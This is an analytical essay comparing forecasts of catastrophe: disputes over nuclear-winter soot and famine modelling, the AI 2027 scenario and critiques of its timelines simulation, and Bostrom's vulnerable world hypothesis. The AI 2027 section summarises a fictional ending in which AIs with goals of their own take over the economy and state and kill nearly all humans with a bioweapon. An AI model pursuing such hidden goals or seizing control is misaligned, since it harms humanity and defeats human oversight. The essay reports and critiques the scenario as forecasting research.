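Simulations of nuclear winter can assume very detailed wars. Robock and colleagues (2019, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) mapped 250 urban targets in India and Pakistan and assigned each a day on which it would be attacked, with no city attacked on the first day. They thought neither country was likely to start a nuclear war over a border skirmish, so their scenario needs further steps before any nuclear weapon is used.

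The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have. Some had assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee suggested four scenarios for future studies, one with 2,000 warheads and the others with 400, 150 and 1.

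Cooling is the best-tested step. Volcanic eruptions have repeatedly put particles into the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 provided a more direct test of how soot would get there, because sunlight heated their smoke until it rose into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. But those fires delivered at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and the usual figure for a small nuclear war is 5 million tonnes, 250 times as much. The fires therefore confirm the mechanism, but modellers are extrapolating far beyond them. The National Academies also note that predictions for the oceans come from a single climate model, and that models handle clouds poorly when the air is extremely smoky.

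### The dispute over soot from a regional war

The sharpest disagreement is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two studies that used the same climate model to simulate the same war, in which each side drops fifty 15-kiloton bombs on the other's cities. Michael Mills and colleagues, from universities and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published the first study in 2014. The second, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), came from Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

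| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | About 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height | Placed at about 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 12 km, from a fire simulation |
| First weeks | 60 to 70 per cent reaches the stratosphere | Most is below 9 km, where rain removes 78 per cent in two months |
| Time for the soot to fall to 37 per cent | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
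| Climate | Coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years | Small effects on temperature, detectable for up to 5 years |

Reisner and colleagues also simulated 5 million tonnes of soot at the height Mills had used, and found cooling similar to the earlier results. The two teams therefore agree about how soot at that height affects the climate, but disagree about the fires that would have to lift it there.

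A simulated fire depends on how much fuel the target holds. Los Alamos simulated the fire in a suburb of Atlanta because it had good data for the area and was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a nuclear target. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) gives the location as the East Lake country club region. In a published comment in 2019, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen calculated that the target area held 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and the whole simulated area 0.91 grams. The usual threshold for a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising air, is 4 grams. A firestorm carries smoke much higher than a fire that spreads with the wind. Hamburg, where Allied bombing caused a firestorm in the Second World War, had between 12 and 47 grams.

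This also explains why the two soot totals are so close. Mills and colleagues' 5 million tonnes come from 100 fires covering 13 square kilometres each, or nearly 4 kilograms of soot per square metre. The Atlanta target area had only 1.4 kilograms of *fuel* per square metre. The Los Alamos study reached a similar total because it simulated a larger area and assumed that all the burnt carbon became soot, whereas in real fires only a small part does. That assumption overestimates the soot but adds none of the heat that lifts it.

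Robock and his co-authors also objected that the simulated air was dry and stable, so the model left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in a smoke cloud. This heat can push the cloud higher. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, although the wartime fires burned for hours.

Los Alamos responded in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) with new simulations that used more fuel, including one at the firestorm threshold of 4 grams and one at about 72 grams. It agreed that its original simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the missing heat from condensation needed more research. But it argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete and would collapse into rubble that burns poorly. Its figures for the heaviest fuel load imply that only about 6 per cent of the soot, or some 1.5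 million tonnes, would reach the stratosphere. Adding fuel does not settle the dispute if the model cannot reproduce a firestorm or leaves out processes that help the smoke rise.

Mills and colleagues did not simulate the fires. They chose the soot's starting height to match a simulation of the Hamburg fire and a Canadian forest fire. But Hess notes that the stratosphere starts at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg and at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan. There is also little historical evidence, because only two cities have suffered a nuclear attack. Hiroshima, with its largely wooden buildings, had a firestorm, and Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven terrain.

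A third team, from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, reached a result between those of the other two in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). When the simulated fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot washed out quickly and the global climate hardly changed. When they burned 16 grams, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies. ZME Science reports that fires in dense cities caused 1 to 1.5 °C of cooling, about three times as much as the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo.

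Ross observes that university scientists have usually found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have usually disputed it. He thinks institutional interests shaped both sides' judgement. The Livermore study doesn't fit this pattern well, because it came from a weapons laboratory and still found substantial cooling when there was enough fuel. The amount of fuel in Karachi or Delhi doesn't depend on who funds the research, and somebody could survey it, so this dispute is easier to settle than most of those about World3. It is harder to find out how a modern concrete city would burn after a nuclear explosion, because nobody can run the experiment.

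### From cooling to famine

A team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia published the best-known famine estimate in *Nature Food* in 2022. They took six amounts of soot from earlier scenarios and used a climate model to calculate the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight. They fed these into models of crops and fisheries, converted the harvests into calories, and counted how many people each country could feed by the end of the second year. These are four of the six cases:

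| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The claim that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people comes from the last row. That row assumes more than twice as many warheads as the largest war the National Academies proposed. But the effect of soot levels off as the amount increases, so less soot would not reduce the toll proportionally. The 47-million-tonne case has less than a third of the soot and still leaves 2.5 billion people without food.

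A large error in the height of the smoke would matter more. In the Los Alamos reply, the share of soot that reached the stratosphere was about a tenth of what Mills found. If the same were true of a war between the superpowers, about 15 million tonnes would reach the stratosphere instead of 150 million. The famine would then be close to the second row, with just under a billion people without food, which would still make it the worst in history.

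For the smallest war, the assumption about trade matters more than the soot. Xia's team assumed that countries would stop trading food altogether. They also calculated that if trade had stopped in 2010 without a war, about 350 million people, or 5 per cent of the world's population, would have lacked enough food. The figure in the first row is lower, at 255 million, because in that case people eat half of the grain normally fed to animals. If countries shared food equally instead, there would be enough for everyone after the smallest war, even with normal waste and livestock farming.

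The same applies to the 47-million-tonne war. In the most optimistic case, people would eat all the crops now fed to animals, waste nothing at home and share food equally across the world. The number of people without food would then fall from 2.5 billion to zero, although the weather and harvests would be as bad as before. The lower number is not necessarily realistic, since hundreds of millions of people are undernourished today even though the world grows enough food for all of them.

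Sharing food could not prevent famine after the largest war. In 2010 the world supplied about 2,855 kilocalories per person per day. In the study, this falls by 77 per cent when half of the animal feed goes to people, which leaves about 650. The study assumes that a person needs 1,911, so even a perfectly organised world could feed only about a third of its people. For a war that produced this much soot, physics largely determines the result.

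The model leaves out changes that could make food shortages milder or worse. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, or people might eat seaweed and other unusual foods. But a war would also destroy supplies of fuel and fertiliser, and more ultraviolet light would damage plants. Other studies add some of the missing responses. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks for balanced diets from foods that could still be produced, and names trade, industry and bad policy as major unknowns. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* plans which frost-resistant crops New Zealand could grow. It assumes that all of New Zealand's trade stops, which is reasonable for worst-case planning but not for predicting deaths.

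### The National Academies report and later studies

The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not connect the four war scenarios it considered to particular outcomes. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates from step to step and is greatest for the fires and their emissions and for the human responses. It recommended that several teams run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the inputs.

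Ross says the report largely avoided judging which studies were more credible. The literature it reviewed mostly agreed that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling, but disagreed about whether that much would reach it. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

Newer papers often take the disputed amount of soot as given. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, and finds that damage to the ozone layer would greatly increase the risk of sunburn in the worst years. Rambler's Russian news article *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины* describes a simulated war on the border between Russia and Ukraine that cooled the northern hemisphere by 1 °C after a year. That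 simulation used the 5 million tonnes from the India–Pakistan scenario, without an estimate of how much fuel there is in eastern Europe. Such studies can show new consequences of the soot, but their agreement with older studies is not evidence that the amount is right.

### If this war, then this cooling

A physical simulation can support the claim that if a war puts a given amount of soot at a given height, the planet will cool by roughly a given amount. Physicists have tested most of the underlying physics on other problems, and rival teams have reproduced the result. Forecasts don't change how smoke behaves, so the claim holds whatever the leaders of the countries involved want or believe.

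A climate simulation of nuclear winter does not estimate how likely the war is. Suppose two experts agree that a certain war would have a 90 per cent chance of causing a nuclear winter, but one puts the chance of that war at 1 in 100 per year and the other at 1 in 1,000. Their estimates of the chance of a nuclear winter from that war are then 0.9 and 0.09 per cent per year, and no climate model can reduce this tenfold difference. Evidence about how likely the war is has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of nuclear restraint or war games in which players decide whether to fire.

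The conditional claim is also weaker for society than for the weather. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a lecture Toon is due to give in October 2026, describes deaths from blast and burns as "relatively easy to compute" and those from environmental changes as difficult to predict. Toon expects that the environmental changes and the breakdown of society together could kill ten times as many people as the explosions. But the famine study counts calories and doesn't simulate governments, riots, migration or the repair of power grids, and the climate simulations behind it stop after about 15 years. Losing billions of people would very probably destroy institutions and technical capacity too, but this is inferred from the death toll, and nobody has simulated whether societies would recover.

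People can also respond to the simulation before any war starts. Sagan argued that a successful first strike would be suicidal, since smoke from the enemy's cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests. Supporters of this view call it self-assured destruction. If leaders believe it, the research makes the war it simulates less likely. Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, suggested to the National Academies committee in 2023 that countries might not fear this outcome equally, because the United States is open and guided by science and other nations are not. More accurate simulations of the smoke will not show whether he is right, because that depends on how governments respond to the research.

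## The AI 2027 forecast and the critique of its simulation

AI forecasters have no equivalent of the physical laws behind nuclear winter models, much of which can be tested on volcanoes and forest fires, so they extend recent trends and fill the gaps with judgement. AI 2027 is the best-known forecast of this kind. The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story with several technical supplements. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. One supplement describes a computer simulation, which critics have criticised in detail. The simulation did not produce the catastrophic ending, so its flaws do not by themselves refute that prediction.

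### What the team simulated and what it wrote

Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, retells the story in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. By early 2027 an invented American company, OpenBrain, has almost automated programming, and China steals its best model. OpenBrain's AIs then speed up the research that produces their successors. Within about a year they are far better than the best humans at every mental task, and they have goals of their own. Staff notice warning signs, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the team considered more likely, the race continues, the AIs gradually take over running the economy and the state, and they kill almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

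The simulation covers much less than the AI 2027 forecast as a whole. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that the company could run in 30 copies for every human research engineer using 5 per cent of its computing power. The program drew a value for each uncertain quantity from a range, calculated the arrival date, and repeated this thousands of times.

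A second supplement estimated how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each stage, the team guessed how long human researchers would need without AI help, then divided that time by the speed-up they expected from the AI available by then. Lifland recalls one stage that would take humans about three years and had a fivefold speed-up, which comes to about seven months.

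Neither calculation models governments, votes or weapons. The dates for the superhuman coder assume that no war or other large catastrophe intervenes and that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The team simulated only one of the four events that lead from a technology to a collapse, the arrival of the technology. It wrote the responses, the damage and the failure to recover by hand, partly with the help of tabletop exercises.

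The story also came before the timelines forecast. Lifland wrote a draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, and the team finished the forecast late in the project. Moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the forecast changed little in it and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning. When the writing began, Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he saw an even chance, was 2027. It had moved somewhat later by publication. After allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland put the median for the superhuman coder at 2030 and Jurkovic put it at 2028. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, by Schwarz, explains that a group from the forecasting company FutureSearch, which also contributed estimates, expected the superhuman coder in 2033.

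Lifland doesn't claim that the details are likely. For example, the team had to give its AIs specific goals, and he remembers giving the ones it chose a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He also points out that a writer who always picks the most likely next event will produce a story that is too calm. If an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52 per cent. This is a good reason to put surprises into a scenario, but not to believe in the particular surprises chosen.

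### The time-horizon method

The simpler version of the simulation extends a trend published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It fits a curve showing how an AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. An AI's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In early 2025 the longest was 15 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 50 per cent horizon, which METR quotes more often, is about five times as long.

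The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and the AI may be much faster. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he recorded the episode, notes that the timings come from people who succeeded, which can give odd results. If only one person in 10,000 can do a task, and that person needs an hour, it counts as a one-hour task.

Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. From 2024 on it doubled about every three and a half months, though few data points support the faster figure. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80 per cent range from 2.5 to 9. They then estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland chose a long horizon because he expected METR's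 tidy tasks to be much easier than real ones. They also made smaller adjustments for the cost and speed of the AI and for companies' unreleased models.

Lifland also had to choose the shape of the curve, and gave a 45 per cent chance to steady doubling, 45 per cent to doublings that get faster and 10 per cent to doublings that get slower. The argument for acceleration is that a person who can plan a one-year project and correct mistakes along the way needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks requires learning many separate skills.

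### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this model. Much of it concerned the accelerating curve. Suppose that the first doubling takes *T*₀ months and that each later one takes a fraction *α* less time than the one before. The first *n* doublings then take *T*₀(1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ)/*α* months. Solving this for *n*, and starting from a horizon of *H*₀, gives the horizon after *t* months:

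*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*))

The team set *α* at 0.1. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take about 4.1 and 3.6 months, and any number of doublings fits within 45 months. The exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket shrinks towards zero. The table compares this curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months, using working years of 2,000 hours and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

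| Months from the start | Each doubling 10 per cent faster | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | 5 years | 64 hours |
| 42 | 6,800 years | 161 hours |
| 45 | infinite | 256 hours |

The accelerating curve reaches infinity at *T*₀/*α*, whatever the starting horizon, so other inputs matter surprisingly little. Lifland's ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's month and a half. With steady doubling, that disagreement puts their dates at 73 and 45 months, more than two years apart. On the accelerating curve, the dates are 37 and 29 months, less than eight months apart.

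A Reddit user tested how much the forecast depends on the starting horizon by changing it in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival of the superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. On the accelerating curve, with the median inputs, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach 15-minute tasks, then go from 15 minutes to infinity in the final month.

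The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the critique point by point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He agreed that the rerun exposed a fault and suggested that the acceleration should begin only once AIs can do tasks several minutes long. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of acceleration. That is fair, since nobody had proposed using the model for AIs that weak. But it means that the formula can't be trusted to give sensible results when its inputs change, and that the forecaster has to correct it by judgement.

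Lifland defends the assumption that the time horizon becomes infinite. He argues that an AI will at some point beat the best human at tasks of any length, so the horizon will have no upper limit, and the curve has to bend upwards before then. Even if he is right, that doesn't determine the date. Filan suggested to him that somebody with other intuitions could fit the past equally well and place the infinity in 2045. Lifland called this problem unavoidable until forecasters agree on which trend to extend.

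### The missing uncertainty and the gap between text and code

Although the program drew the doubling time from a range, it kept *α* at exactly 0.1 in every accelerating run. Lifland later told AXRP that the choice was crude and had seemed roughly reasonable. The value strongly affects the curve, which reaches infinity at 90 months if *α* is 0.05 and at 30 months if it is 0.15. But when Lifland replaced the single value with a range, the median date moved by only about a month. Values above and below 0.1 partly cancel out in a median, even when they spread the individual results much further apart.

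Giving *α* a range of values does not account for the possibility that the curve has a different shape. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched almost equally well. One put the horizon at infinity by 2030, and the other put it at only a few months in the same year. Mowshowitz accepts that the data are consistent with very different futures but sees this as a reason to use judgement, since a forecaster has more information about AI than those 11 points.

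Another problem was that the model had AIs speed up AI research as they improved, even in the runs with "steady" doubling, so those runs accelerated too. titotal ran this part backwards and found that it made progress in 2025 about 66 per cent faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was between 3 and 30 per cent.

A bug that the team described in December 2025 probably explains why 2022 looked so slow. Suppose that AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 now and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland and Jurkovic intended the part above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The program instead applied the growth to the whole multiplier and got 3.06. When run backwards, the faulty formula falls below 1, which the intended one never does. The bug made the median date about nine months too early.

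The write-up also gave a misleading picture of the version the team preferred, called "benchmarks and gaps". This version starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to get from high scores there to real work. The text showed a curve fitted to past scores, which predicted that AIs would reach the level of the best humans in 2026. The program instead used date ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves, from September 2025 to January 2031 in Lifland's case. The write-up listed these ranges in a table, but a reader could easily have thought they came from the curve.

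A widely shared graph of the accelerating time horizon didn't come from the simulation either. Its caption said that each doubling got 15 per cent easier, but the program used 10 per cent. Readers who compared new AI models with that graph weren't testing the forecast.

### Lifland's reply and the revised model

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty and promised to correct the graph and the unclear passages. They also withdrew one of their arguments for acceleration. AI companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model, and the team had counted the shrinking delay as a sign of faster progress. titotal pointed out that the shrinking delay implies slower progress, because if older models were ready months before their release, the real gap between them and today's models is longer than the release dates suggest.

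The forecasters still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland agreed that it would be good to check more of the model against data, but said nobody could yet do so without leaving out factors that plainly matter. He called it the "least bad" model of its kind. Publishing it showed people where the dates in AI 2027 came from and let others criticise or improve them. Mowshowitz adds that the least bad model must also be good enough to use. He thinks this one is, and that its faults affect the date more than the general course of events.

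Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another reader, Peter Johnson. The largest correction was for diminishing returns. The first version assumed that an AI that doubled the speed of research would also double progress, which would be true only if discoveries never became harder to make. Correcting this moved the median of the time-horizon version 13 months later. All the changes together moved it from August 2027 to February 2029, and moved the median of the preferred version from December 2028 to March 2030. Most of the shift came from this correction, and much less from the uncertainty about *α*.

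At the end of 2025 the team replaced the simulation with a new one, the AI Futures Model. It ties the time horizon to the computing power and research that go into AI, because the growth of both may slow down. It also gives a clearer condition for a runaway improvement in software. Suppose that a tenfold gain in the efficiency of AI software multiplies research effort by 10^M, and that the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. Each tenfold gain then takes 10^(β − M) times as long as the last, so improvement runs away if M is larger than β and slows down if M is smaller. If M is larger by 0.3, for example, each gain takes about half as long as the one before.

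A small error in β or M can change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Lifland estimates β from the history of AI since the 2010s. For M he relies partly on surveys about how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than typical ones. This method is easier to check than a date entered by hand, but the survey answers are still opinions. The disputed acceleration has also become more important, because Lifland now gives accelerating curves a probability of about 90 per cent, with a wide range for how strongly they accelerate.

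### Whether a flawed model can guide decisions

titotal objected most of all to people basing serious life decisions on such a model, and recommended plans that work however AI develops. Mowshowitz replies that people have to decide anyway. Someone who ignores AI 2027 is relying on another forecast, perhaps an unstated one in which little changes. Plans that suit every pace of progress may also not exist. A person who expects human-level AI within a few years might go straight into politics, while one who expects it in 30 years would do better to build up expertise first.

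This is a good argument for acting under uncertainty, but the model's accuracy matters more when a precaution is expensive relative to the loss it would prevent. Lifland's revised versions put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at 25 to 40 per cent. He put it at more than 10 per cent even for someone who rejects the inherent acceleration but accepts the rest of the model. Suppose that a precaution costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20 if superhuman coders arrived by then. It is worth taking when the chance is above 5 per cent, so both sides of the dispute should take it. If the loss were 5, the precaution would be worth taking only when the chance is above 20 per cent, and the decision could depend on a curve whose shape nobody has established.

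The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as vindication of his long-standing view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling", and suggested that the team should have submitted its work to a journal. Mowshowitz called this absurd, arguing that the critique was itself successful peer review and that the traditional kind is broken.

Open publication worked well in one respect, since titotal found so many problems only because the team had released its code, which a journal's referees might never have run. But titotal had meant to ignore AI 2027 until a video about it reached millions of people. This kind of review therefore covers work that is already popular, and only after the public has read it. It can also miss errors, as the team did not describe the bug in the speed-up until eight months after publication.

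Cowen's other demand, for formal modelling, fits this case less well. The timelines forecast was already a formal model, and much of its weakness lay in numbers that nobody had measured and a referee could not have supplied. The demand applies better to the rest of AI 2027. The supplements' timing calculations do not include how likely it is that a superhuman AI would have harmful goals, that its makers would fail to notice, and that governments would let the race go on. A formal model of those steps would also need many guesses, but critics could see each guess and vary it, as titotal did with the starting horizon.

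### The forecast against events

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. This figure is an average over categories of prediction. The team preferred it to the average over individual predictions, which was 75 per cent, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

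The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real software faults, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 per cent. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart in their progress, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

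The result for time horizons depends on what the measurements are compared with. METR's 80 per cent horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original simulation, taken from the runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that the team had circulated.

If progress stayed at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would move this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

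The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and have moved earlier since. They now predict the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful for writing software that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, so the dates are not directly comparable with those from 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity (2026) reports that Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Shifts of a year or more within a few months suggest that readers should not rely heavily on any one of these medians.

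Time horizons are also getting harder to measure. When Filan recorded the interview, METR's highest 50 per cent horizon was about 14 hours, and he and Lifland agreed that AIs had nearly outgrown its set of tasks. On a typical run that matches the story's timing, the 80 per cent horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR would need much longer tasks to test that.

### What the pace can and cannot confirm

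A roughly right pace supports the team's view that AI would improve quickly in 2025, and counts against forecasts in which progress stalled that year. It does little to confirm the accelerating curve, because after 12 months that curve reaches 1.9 hours and the steady curve reaches 1.6, too close to tell apart using a handful of AI models. The two separate clearly only in the second and third years. The pace score also measures only how fast the story's events are arriving, so it cannot show whether later events will follow in the same order, or at all.

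The most important untested part is how much AI speeds up AI research, because the rapid rise to superintelligence depends on it. In the original simulation, Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make progress in AI software 8.5 times as fast. The effects measured so far are much smaller. In METR's randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. Technical staff at the AI company Anthropic later estimated that AI had about doubled their own coding speed. That implies a much smaller gain for research as a whole, since experiments still have to wait for computing power.

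The team counts this as behind pace, mainly because it had set its starting estimate for early 2025 too high. A commenter from the team's side on the AI Futures Project blog says the grading is therefore arguably too harsh, since the speed-up did grow considerably during the year. That may be so, but growth from a low base does not show that the feedback will become strong enough to sustain itself. Evidence on that question is also becoming scarce, because METR finds it hard to recruit programmers who will work without AI for comparison.

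The gradings offer even less evidence about the ending. Figures for revenue, computing power and time horizons do not test whether advanced AIs will acquire hostile goals or whether a committee will vote to keep racing. They also do not settle how fast AI will spread through the economy, which the story needs to happen before the AIs can do without people. Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. That difficulty reflects the team's beliefs about rival governments, and would do so even if AI had advanced twice or half as fast.

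## Whether one technology is enough to bring down a civilisation

In the worse ending of AI 2027, one technology destroys civilisation within a few years. Collapse scholars such as Roman distrust such stories because the societies they study usually fell to several pressures at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case that a single invention could bring down a civilisation.

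### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything. So far they have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks luck, rather than careful policy, explains why nobody has drawn one.

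In his main example, Bostrom changes the history of the atomic bomb so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his scenario, governments might ban research in nuclear physics, but dismissed students would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Police might confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb any more.

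If a technology let anyone destroy a city, very few people would have to want to do it for the danger to be serious. If one person in ten million would destroy a city given the chance, a world of 8 billion people contains 800 such people. If only 1,000 people could build a bomb that powerful, and they were no more destructive than anyone else, the chance that even one of them would use it to destroy a city is about 1 in 10,000.

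Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless society leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and nobody can reliably solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

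Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table adds whether the technology must spread widely before it can do the damage.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Needs wide use? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | So many people can cause mass destruction that some of them do | Yes |
| Safe first strike | A few powerful actors gain by attacking before their rivals | No |
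| Worse global warming | A great many actors each do a little harm for ordinary reasons | Yes |
| Surprising strangelets | An experiment that seemed safe destroys the planet | No |

The first-strike example shows how a technical detail can change what rational governments do. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had nuclear forces, notably on submarines, that could survive an attack, so striking first offered little safety. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to fire before the other did.

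The danger of a hidden flaw also has some basis in history. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists calculated that their new bomb would yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not contribute. During the Second World War, Manhattan Project scientists had to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. Bostrom considers it lucky that the calculation scientists got wrong was the one about Castle Bravo's yield and not this earlier one.

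These examples show that a black ball is conceivable, but not that one exists. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His threshold for devastation is also lower than collapse. An event qualifies if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. A society might suffer either of these and still keep most of its institutions.

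The most doubtful assumption is that society would stay in its default condition while the danger grew. Bostrom replies that general protection would require worldwide real-time surveillance and far stronger global governance, in some cases before anyone invents the technology. He accepts that narrower measures could help against particular threats. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Nobody knows how well such measures would work against an invention not yet imagined.

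### What counts as the cause

Under the hypothesis, a technology is enough to bring down a civilisation only when the three social conditions also hold. A bomb made of glass and a battery, for example, would do little harm if police could stop every bomber or if nobody wanted to use it.

Roman also puts more weight on a society's earlier fragility than on the final blow, so the disagreement is about how unusual that fragility has to be. Bostrom thinks the modern world in its ordinary state, with rival governments and imperfect police, would be fragile enough.

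### Slow diffusion and many points of control

In the case of AI, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think people will adopt it gradually and can keep control of it as they do. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI policy, says they expect AI's impacts to unfold over decades and existing institutions to be sufficient to maintain human control.

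The argument separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, and a code editor built on it is the product. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people change how they work to suit the technology. He stresses that testing a model does not show whether a product based on it is useful. Electricity spread in a similar way. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the whole factory around small motors, which took decades.

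Each stage also gives somebody a chance to intervene. A company can decline to release a product, a regulator can forbid its use in hospitals, and a customer can stop buying it. In a May 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from many kinds of shocks.

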